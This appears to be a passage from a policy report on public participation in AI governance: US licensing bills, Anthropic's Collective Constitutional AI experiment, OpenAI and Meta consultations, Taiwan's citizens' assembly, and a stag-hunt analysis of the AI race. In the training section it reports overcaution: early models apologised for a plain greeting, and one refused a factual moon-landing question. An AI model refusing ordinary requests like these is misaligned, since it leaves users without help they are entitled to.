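Suppose a regulator can review ten models a year and developers submit 20, counting major updates. Under a licence, ten models would be waiting at the end of the first year and 20 at the end of the second, and people would go without the benefits of the safe ones. Under the American AI Security Act, the ten models left unreviewed each year would go on sale anyway, and any unsafe ones could harm people. The fees that Congress introduced in 1992 shortened a similar queue at the Food and Drug Administration. Jayapal would fund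 her authority from charter fees too, which would raise the same worry about a regulator that depends on the companies it regulates.

The objection about political abuse is harder to answer with money. A president could delay a critic's model or approve a friend's too easily, and outsiders would struggle to tell because much of the evidence on dangerous abilities has to stay secret. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in February and June shows how much a company can lose when it is on bad terms with the government, though it doesn't prove that anyone misused power. In November Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a security scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. House Democrats have also opened an inquiry, still unresolved, into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the commerce secretary,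 Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. SAFE would give the commerce secretary the power to block releases.

The risk of political abuse is a reason to limit a veto more than to reject one, since the June halt shows that officials can already stop a model without a licensing law. A published standard and written reasons would make favouritism easier to spot. Court review also helps, but Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed to the model until the government wins, while under the Senate draft the company loses sales until it wins, unless a judge suspends the block. Lawmakers could split the risk by letting officials halt a model for two weeks on their own authority and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

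### What the texts offer the public

The review under the executive order involves only the developer and the government. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would give people more information about models, and SAFE is meant to increase transparency, but none of these texts is reported to give the public a say in whether a model goes on sale. Obernolte and Trahan invited comments from stakeholders, experts and the public on their June draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, while Beyer asked for further input on SAFE from "experts and safety leaders".

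The Senate negotiators had published no text of their bill by mid-September. Reuters learned the terms from two aides, a person familiar with the deliberations and a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one lobbyist was discussing the bill before voters could read it. The public saw Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

Jayapal's framework goes furthest toward public participation. Each chartered company would have a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the federal authority. If the other directors could outvote these two, Arnstein would probably have called the seats placation. Congress would vote on the largest companies' charters, giving elected representatives a veto over who may build AI, though not over each model. These votes would also give the companies a reason to spend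 heavily on those representatives' campaigns.

Voters have had some effect through ordinary elections. In an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers and will take control on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hoped to pass the summer bill before then.

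The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto by Trump on their own. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. By early December, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

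## Collective Constitutional AI: the public writes rules for a model

In 2023 Anthropic let about 1,000 Americans write the rules for an experimental language model. This gave them a more direct part in shaping AI than most bills in Congress would. OpenAI and Meta have also asked the public how their models should behave. In each case the company decided what to do with the answers, and it asked how a model should behave rather than whether to release it.

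Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023 its own staff wrote the list, borrowing from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the thousands of individual choices by paid raters that developers otherwise rely on. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that seeks public input into AI development, worked with Anthropic to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Five of its seven authors did the work at Anthropic.

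### Who took part

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had produced many nonsensical answers.

The filter limited the sample to Americans who were already following AI, although the technology also affects people who ignore it. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of ChatGPT without reading about AI or discussing it, and the filter still excluded the 42% who had not heard of it.

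Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after at least 30 votes they could add their own rules. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants could not discuss the rules with one another.

The published totals are 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but their totals give 38, so one of the counts may be wrong. CIP's moderators removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, leaving 275, about a quarter of the published total.

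Some removals were matters of judgement. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which shares the paper's title, the moderators also dropped a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. That rule concerned who may use a product, and no constitution can train a model to follow it. The moderators would probably also have dropped a demand not to release the model.

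### From votes to principles

Polis maps participants in two dimensions, placing people who voted alike close together, and then divides them into clusters. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The total exceeds 1,002, apparently because the chart includes participants the researchers later removed as invalid.

The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus". They estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with the statement, and multiplied the two probabilities:

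score = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B).

Multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement makes it hard for the larger group to outvote the smaller one. The researchers accepted statements in order of score until they had 95 different ideas, as many as they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. The table uses invented votes to show how the rule works.

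| Agreement in group A (708 people) | Agreement in group B (386 people) | Agreement overall | Score | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | yes |
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | no |
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | no |

The statement in the second row is more popular overall than the one in the first, but it fails because too few people in the smaller group agree with it.

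*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this, because a statement needed the agreement of about 72% of each group to pass. But it protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form a cluster. A rule rejected by 10% of each group and accepted by everyone else would have scored 0.81 and passed easily, even if those 10% were the people it affected most.

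Researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result, published in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution.

About half the ideas in the two lists overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often describes good behaviour than bad. Anthropic's list has many more principles against a model wanting power or an identity of its own, though the public also wanted responses "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

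The search for consensus removed most of the hard choices. Participants voted on a rule that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on the opposite rule, but neither got enough support in both groups. Some of the rules that passed are too vague to settle much, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "least scary". Others can conflict, such as a rule favoring openness "without filter" and one favoring the least harmful response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

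### Training and testing the model

In Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a constitution. Anthropic uses many of these choices to train a preference model, which then rewards the language model for giving responses like the ones picked. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time.

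The first versions were annoying because their training had rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. One replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it called inappropriate and harmful. The researchers had to rebalance the training. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a citizens' group with a good constitution would still depend on a developer's engineers.

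| Test | Model trained on the public's rules | Model trained on Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which come from people comparing responses from two models and choosing the better one. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. The harmlessness gap is small. The paper calls it "only just statistically significant", while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. The paper's table also labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

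The model trained on the public's rules had lower bias scores in all nine categories of a test called BBQ, including age, disability and physical appearance. BBQ asks questions about short passages that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a passage might describe two people without revealing which of them struggled with a phone, and a biased model would pick the older one. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small.

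In a test based on opinion polls, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model, and a model that follows such a rule will give answers less like their own.

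The model trained on the public's rules answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

### What the comparison can show

The two models had the same data, settings and random seeds and differed only in their constitutions, so the experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it noticeably less capable. Without such evidence, a developer could refuse public input by arguing that it would ruin the product.

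This result is weaker evidence that public authorship reduced bias, because the constitutions also differed in style and length. The researchers had removed repetition from the public's list but not from Anthropic's, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. A third model, trained on an edited version of Anthropic's list, would have helped separate the effect of the public's values from that of the editing. The researchers also compared only one final model for each constitution, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

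None of the tests measured whether the model followed its rules, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions for models, describes this as a question nobody had yet investigated. Anthropic also used the same set of prompts to train both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's rules had little to do with those prompts. Paid raters compared the finished models, so it is unclear whether the participants would have liked the model their rules produced.

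### What OpenAI and Meta did

In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting up a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the winners found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. One team produced chatbot guidelines, including on vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

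The grants led OpenAI to form a new "Collective Alignment" team but did not immediately change its models. The team's work contributed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had influenced some of the revisions to the document.

A larger exercise followed in August. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

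It is hard to tell from that figure how strongly the public supports the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model that did the ranking had learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's researchers turned some into proposals and sent them through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, lists one adopted change, a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants favoured allowing political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults, but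 OpenAI did not adopt either change.

OpenAI reasonably argued that someone who ranks four responses to one prompt can't see what happens when a political campaign sends millions of personalised messages. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and it could have explained the wider risk and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with the participants.

OpenAI agreed in principle with the survey participants' request to allow erotica, but wanted more research and safeguards first. Less than two months later, in October 2025, it announced that it would allow erotic content for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). There is no evidence that the survey caused the change. Like the AIDS activists, the participants pressed for fewer restrictions.

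LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that OpenAI kept the final decision. The existing Model Spec was the default, and the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to persuade OpenAI's reviewers to change it. That burden was heavier for the most basic rules, because OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change those in response to public input.

Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on what it called community forums. In the first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Unlike participants in the Polis experiment, they had the chance to deliberate. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, calls it one of the most ambitious by any private company. His *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) reports that it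 has grown into a joint effort by several companies to ask people around the world how AI should be designed, but doesn't name a change to any model that resulted.

### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company presents people's involvement as empowering while keeping control. They argued that much of what developers call participation is unrecognised labour or brief consultation. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues added that companies can co-opt participation, and that participation is no substitute for democratic government. Huang and colleagues cite Birhane's paper for the difference between inclusion and participation. People whose writing is in a model's training data are included, but they have no say in how the model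 behaves.

The instructions that participants saw, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reproduces in an appendix, are some of the best evidence for the charge. Participants read that the chatbot "will be widely used" and that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They could reasonably have concluded that they were writing rules for a commercial product. But their rules went into a research model, and Anthropic had no obligation to use any of them in Claude.

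The organisers anticipated some of this criticism. In the paper's ethics statement, they avoid claiming that the results represent the will of the American public, and admit that their work could distract from the need for public input into a company's governance. They also published the votes, the code and a list of their own judgement calls, including several they were unsure about. Outsiders can use this material to check whether the organisers distorted what the public said. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to publish it.

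This addresses the suspicion of manipulation better than the complaint about power. Participants had real influence within the experiment, because Anthropic trained the research model on whatever passed the vote, after moderation and editing. But they had no enforceable influence over Anthropic's products, and Arnstein would have classed the exercise as consultation.

### Who writes the rules now

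When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle to Claude's constitution based on this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the old list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI also writes its own Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way the company gets public feedback. No major developer appears to have released a model trained mainly on rules that the public wrote.

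Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, argues that the public should have more than a chance to comment, because no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. He proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve two years after three months of training. The council would select three constitutions, and companies would have to train their models on one of them to win federal contracts that require a constitution. Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few would. He also expects many private customers to prefer models that meet the government's standard.

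The council would choose constitutions but not draft them. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would analyse the candidates and recommend a review if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate. The next council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

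The link to contracts would give the council leverage that the 2023 participants lacked, because a company would lose money if it ignored the council's choice. The council's power would still depend heavily on which constitutions it could choose from. A company has lawyers and researchers who can write a polished constitution, while a citizens' group would need 100,000 signatures before the council looked at its draft. Experts in government and industry would also compile the council's training materials, so some of the companies would help teach the people choosing between their constitutions.

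The council would also be small. If organisers drew 100 people at random, they would have a more than one-in-three chance of drawing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. They could reserve places for some groups, but not for every group with a distinctive interest in how AI behaves. Assemblies convened outside companies face the same problem.

The government would also need a way to tell whether a model followed the constitution it was trained on. Frazier considers current constitutions very effective, but does not say who would have to prove compliance or how strong the evidence would have to be. If training on an approved text were enough, a company could win the contract with a model that often broke the rules. If the company had to show good behaviour across all government uses, it would need much better tests than the 2023 experiment used.

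Even a successful council would leave decisions about release to others. A company willing to go without federal contracts could release a model trained on any rules it liked. The council also could not stop a company that had adopted an approved constitution from releasing a model capable of serious cyberattacks.

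## Citizens' assemblies on AI: from Taiwan to a proposed global assembly

Frazier's council is only a proposal, but governments have already convened randomly selected people to discuss AI. Taiwan held one of the best-documented assemblies in March 2024, and Audrey Tang, its digital minister at the time, credits it with shaping a law against online fraud. In September 2026, Tang and the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI.

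### One afternoon in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned the event from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 randomly generated phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). From the respondents, they selected a group that matched the population by gender, age and region, and they separately recruited some people who worked in digital industries. On 23 March, 447 people spent the afternoon in 44 online groups of about ten.

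Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal and watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. Software allocated speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after the event, a method known as deliberative polling. Deliberative polling measures what individuals think after discussion, so the groups didn't have to agree on a common text.

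Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists four questions on its page *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large online platforms or government supervision of them. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", help users maintain it, and raise standards for it. None was about whether a developer should release a model.

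Most participants already supported nearly every proposal before the discussion, and support for most proposals fell slightly afterward. The table gives some results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, and counts a score of 6 or more out of 10 as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
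| Platforms bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government bears primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that violate the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

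At least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should, so their answers did not settle the choice in the first question. The proposal to suspend AI systems comes closest to shifting the burden of proof. Someone would first have to find that a system had violated the standards, but the system would then stay out of use until it passed a review.

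Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, by far the biggest change. In its summary of the survey, the ministry mentioned two small rises in support for other proposals but reported this fall only in the detailed list, and did not explain it. Participants may have learned that disclosure could help people trick the algorithms, but that is a guess.

### Did the assembly produce the fraud law?

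In a later talk, Tang said of the participants' suggestions, "We translated those ideas into law." The legislature passed the main law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, in July 2024. It makes platforms such as Facebook responsible for keeping fraudulent advertisements off their services.

The government had been working on the problem for much longer. It issued an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and had since amended five laws, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024). One of those laws already barred platforms from running unlawful investment ads, and by October 2023 officials had approved rules to enforce it, as the Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* reports.

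Pressure was also growing in the legislature. On 7 March 2024 an opposition member complained to Tang that fraud cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Tang blamed generative AI for much of the increase and hoped that amendments to the Electronic Signature Act would pass quickly and make impersonation harder. Two weeks later, two days before the assembly, the Interior Ministry announced that it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would submit it in late April, the Taipei Times reported.

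The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May. According to Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, foreign platforms would need a legal representative in Taiwan. Platforms that lacked one, or ignored an order to remove an advertisement, would face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million (about US$77,000 to US$770,000).

The assembly therefore did not cause the government to write the law. It could still have influenced the details, because almost seven weeks passed between the assembly and the Cabinet's approval. In interviews, Tang has credited participants with the idea of slowing a platform's connections for each day that it ignored the rules, and the bill did allow bandwidth limits for severe breaches. The bill also required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people, which fits the participants' support for labels. Showing that the assembly added either provision would require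 comparing the bill with the draft as it stood before 23 March. The ministry's report on the assembly says that the bill was in line with what the public wanted, which is a weaker claim than Tang's.

The assembly's subject also changed in Tang's later account. The official questions were about information integrity in general, but Tang said the government convened the assembly in response to scam advertisements. Tang also explained that Taiwan could not simply censor content from the top down, which suggests a more plausible role for the assembly. When critics accused it of censorship, a government that already wanted to regulate platforms could point to 447 ordinary people, most of whom supported fines.

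Tang reports that advertisements impersonating other people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. This is encouraging evidence that the law worked, although platforms' own measures may have contributed. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, a period that began months before the law took effect. Even if the law worked, that would be little evidence about the assembly, because the government had planned to legislate anyway.

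The clearest official response to the assembly was a meeting on 17 April, at which the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies. The companies expressed a "positive attitude" towards submitting their language models to a government evaluation centre, which had opened the previous December and which they did not have to use.

### How far discussion changed people's minds

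The 447 participants matched the wider population on gender, age and region. Tang has called them "statistically the same as the wider polity", but about 88% had been to college, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, well above the organisers' target of about 54%. Fewer than 1 in 100 text messages brought a usable reply. People who answer a government message about AI probably trust the government more, and care more about AI, than people who ignore it. The organisers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, but weighting can't recover the views of people who never replied.

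Discussion made participants more aware of both the benefits and the harms of AI. The share who expected it to benefit their daily lives rose by 9 percentage points to 76.5%, and the share who expected it to harm them rose from 16% to 35%. Their scores on a knowledge test also rose by about half a question on average.

Taiwan's study had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without taking part, so nobody can tell whether participants changed their answers because of the discussion, something in the handbook, or having seen the questions before. Some changes may be noise. Support for making platforms detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points, a net shift of about 11 of the 436 people who completed both surveys. If one participant in eight switched sides, in either direction, chance alone could easily move the total by 3 points. The fall in support for disclosing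 algorithms, about 120 people, is much too large to be noise.

Studies of other subjects suggest that deliberation itself can change opinions. In 2019 James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, and his colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care, and gave the same surveys to 844 people who stayed at home. The most polarising proposals generally lost support among those who attended, compared with the control group. The slight drop in support for strong measures in Taiwan looks similar, but only a controlled study on AI could confirm that deliberation caused it.

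A control group would not show how much the organisers influenced the result. In Taiwan the project team wrote the options and the handbook, and seven experts reviewed the materials and suggested which experts should answer questions. Three of the four questions presupposed that platforms should use AI to protect information. There is no sign that the team slanted the materials, but the ministry had an interest in the outcome, and participants' trust in the ministry rose by 9 points during the afternoon. Holding two assemblies on the same subject with different organisers and experts would be a good test of the organisers' influence. If the assemblies reached different conclusions, officials would know not to rely heavily on either.

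### Panels in Belgium and the European Union

Belgium gave its participants much more time. It invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends between February and April 2024 discussing what they wanted from AI in the EU. EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to affect who would bear the burden of proof under the Act. It could still advise on how to apply the law or what to do next.

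In 2026, a larger European panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, The Brussels Times reports. AI was one of many subjects, alongside social media, political transparency, education and preparing for crises. Anyone could also contribute through an online platform or attend one of more than 500 local events.

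As is normal after a consultation, the Commission said the recommendations would "inform its work" on democratic resilience, and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen thanked the participants for "thoughtful and valuable contributions".

| | Taiwan, 2024 | Belgium, 2024 | European Union, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 447 | 60 | about 150 |
| Length | one afternoon | three weekends | three sessions over three months |
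| Subject | platforms and information integrity | AI in the EU | democratic resilience, including AI |
| Duty to follow the results | none | none | none |

Other assemblies have had stronger links to a decision. In 2017, Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum the following year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. The convention cost more than €5 million, which is a lot for advice that a government may ignore but very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

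### Proposals for a global assembly

A national assembly has little influence over models that companies develop in another country. Landemore (2023) argued for a more global approach in an early version of the plan she wrote with Tang and Andrew Sorota. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped a permanent assembly could teach millions of people about AI governance and counter the arms race between nations. The assembly they had in mind was then starting with climate change. In 2021, an earlier global assembly of 100 people had deliberated online and presented a declaration to the UN climate conference in Glasgow, which had no duty to act on it.

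The campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI wants to make assemblies a regular part of international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. The British group Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations to the UN for its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash without public involvement. The campaign is building grassroots support, which may take years.

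Landemore doubted that there was so much time. In August 2026, her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed starting with a consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which together reach a large part of the world's population. The chatbots would ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it, and would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months. Next, people would discuss the draft online. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

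She acknowledges weaknesses in the first stage. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The companies would also control the models that summarise the public's views, so she wants several models to work on the draft and the later, human stages to check the result.

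*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published on 23 September, applies the idea to a narrower question, how fast companies should develop frontier AI. The heads of several AI companies had just backed Amodei's call to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still can't slow down by agreement alone, because they are racing one another within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the race with China to defend the race between companies. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

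### Is the race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often use to describe arms races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag and would leave only for fear that someone else will leave first.

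In the AI race as a stag hunt, the stag represents enough time to make frontier AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead. A table with invented payoffs for one country shows how close the two games are.

| What this country does | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

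The two games differ only in the value of racing alone, which is 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. In both, a country should race if its rival does. The warning that China will win if America slows down is therefore true in both games, so it can't be used to tell which one the two countries are playing. Knowing what each country would do if it were certain the other had stopped would tell us more, because it would stop too in a stag hunt but race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

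Whether assurance can work depends on whether the countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so a country should hold back when *q* is above two-thirds. Trustworthy evidence can raise *q* above that threshold without anyone having to enforce the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of *q*, so evidence that the rival has stopped doesn't change the choice.

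With more players, each needs greater confidence in the others. Suppose six companies are racing and a single defector would spoil the slowdown. If a company thinks each of its five rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, then by its estimate there is only a 59% chance that all five will. It would keep racing, even though every company would prefer the slowdown.

The leaders of several companies have behaved like players in a stag hunt, who want assurance that the others will cooperate. OpenAI's complaint about pausing alone fits this pattern. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that hoped to overtake its rivals during a pause could make them too.

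President Trump's comments fit the prisoner's dilemma better. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he would see a Chinese pause as an opportunity. He might be overstating his view to strengthen his bargaining position, but Beijing can't be sure of that, so it has a reason to keep racing.

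Whether a country faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −5 if it ends in disaster, and keep the other payoffs the same. If a government believes the chance of disaster is 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, more than the 4 from holding back together, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes the chance is 20%, racing alone is worth only 3, so it faces a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang treat the lead as something that "might ruin everyone", which in effect assumes a high probability of disaster. Their claim seems right for governments that share this assumption, but many officials don't. Persuading them would require better evidence about the danger, which an assembly of ordinary citizens can't produce.

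### Who would convene the assembly, and who would believe it?

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides find credible. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust these evaluators, because the companies choose them and set the risk thresholds.

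An assembly, rather than the companies, could set the limits on acceptable risk and the speed of development. It would be less useful for checking whether countries were complying with an agreement. Its members couldn't tell whether a government was training a model in a secret data centre, so they would have to rely on inspectors, and a country that distrusted the inspectors would have no better reason to trust the assembly. Each side would also demand positive evidence that the other was keeping its promise. With the payoffs above, both would resume racing if a report left either side only 60% confident of this.

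Who convenes the assembly affects that trust. Under Landemore's August plan, the companies would start the process with their chatbots and the UN would convene the final global assembly. The UN may be the least objectionable choice, but its members are the national governments that the September proposal seeks independence from. If an AI company paid for the assembly or asked the first questions, critics could reasonably suspect that it had influenced the answers, as they did with the company-run exercises.

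Fair selection could also put off the most powerful governments. If organisers gave out 1,000 seats in proportion to population, about 170 would go to people from China and about 40 to Americans. A US president who rejects a slowdown is unlikely to accept one from a body in which Americans hold 4% of the seats. Organisers would need the Chinese government to let them recruit people at random and let those people speak freely. If Chinese officials could approve the members or punish them for what they said, the US government would treat those members as representatives of the Chinese government.

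The result of Landemore's August plan would not be legally binding. She compares the proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by violating. This might be enough in a stag hunt, where players who want to cooperate need only a reason to trust one another, but it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because only a large enough penalty would make racing unattractive to each side. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips. That could hurt a country that must import its chips, but it would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

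An assembly might also decide against a slowdown, even if some people supported it because they expected one. Hendrix describes five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls give only broad indications of what people think of particular proposals. The participants in Taiwan became slightly less keen on most restrictions after discussing them. People in poorer countries might also care more than Americans do about delays to better medicine or teaching.

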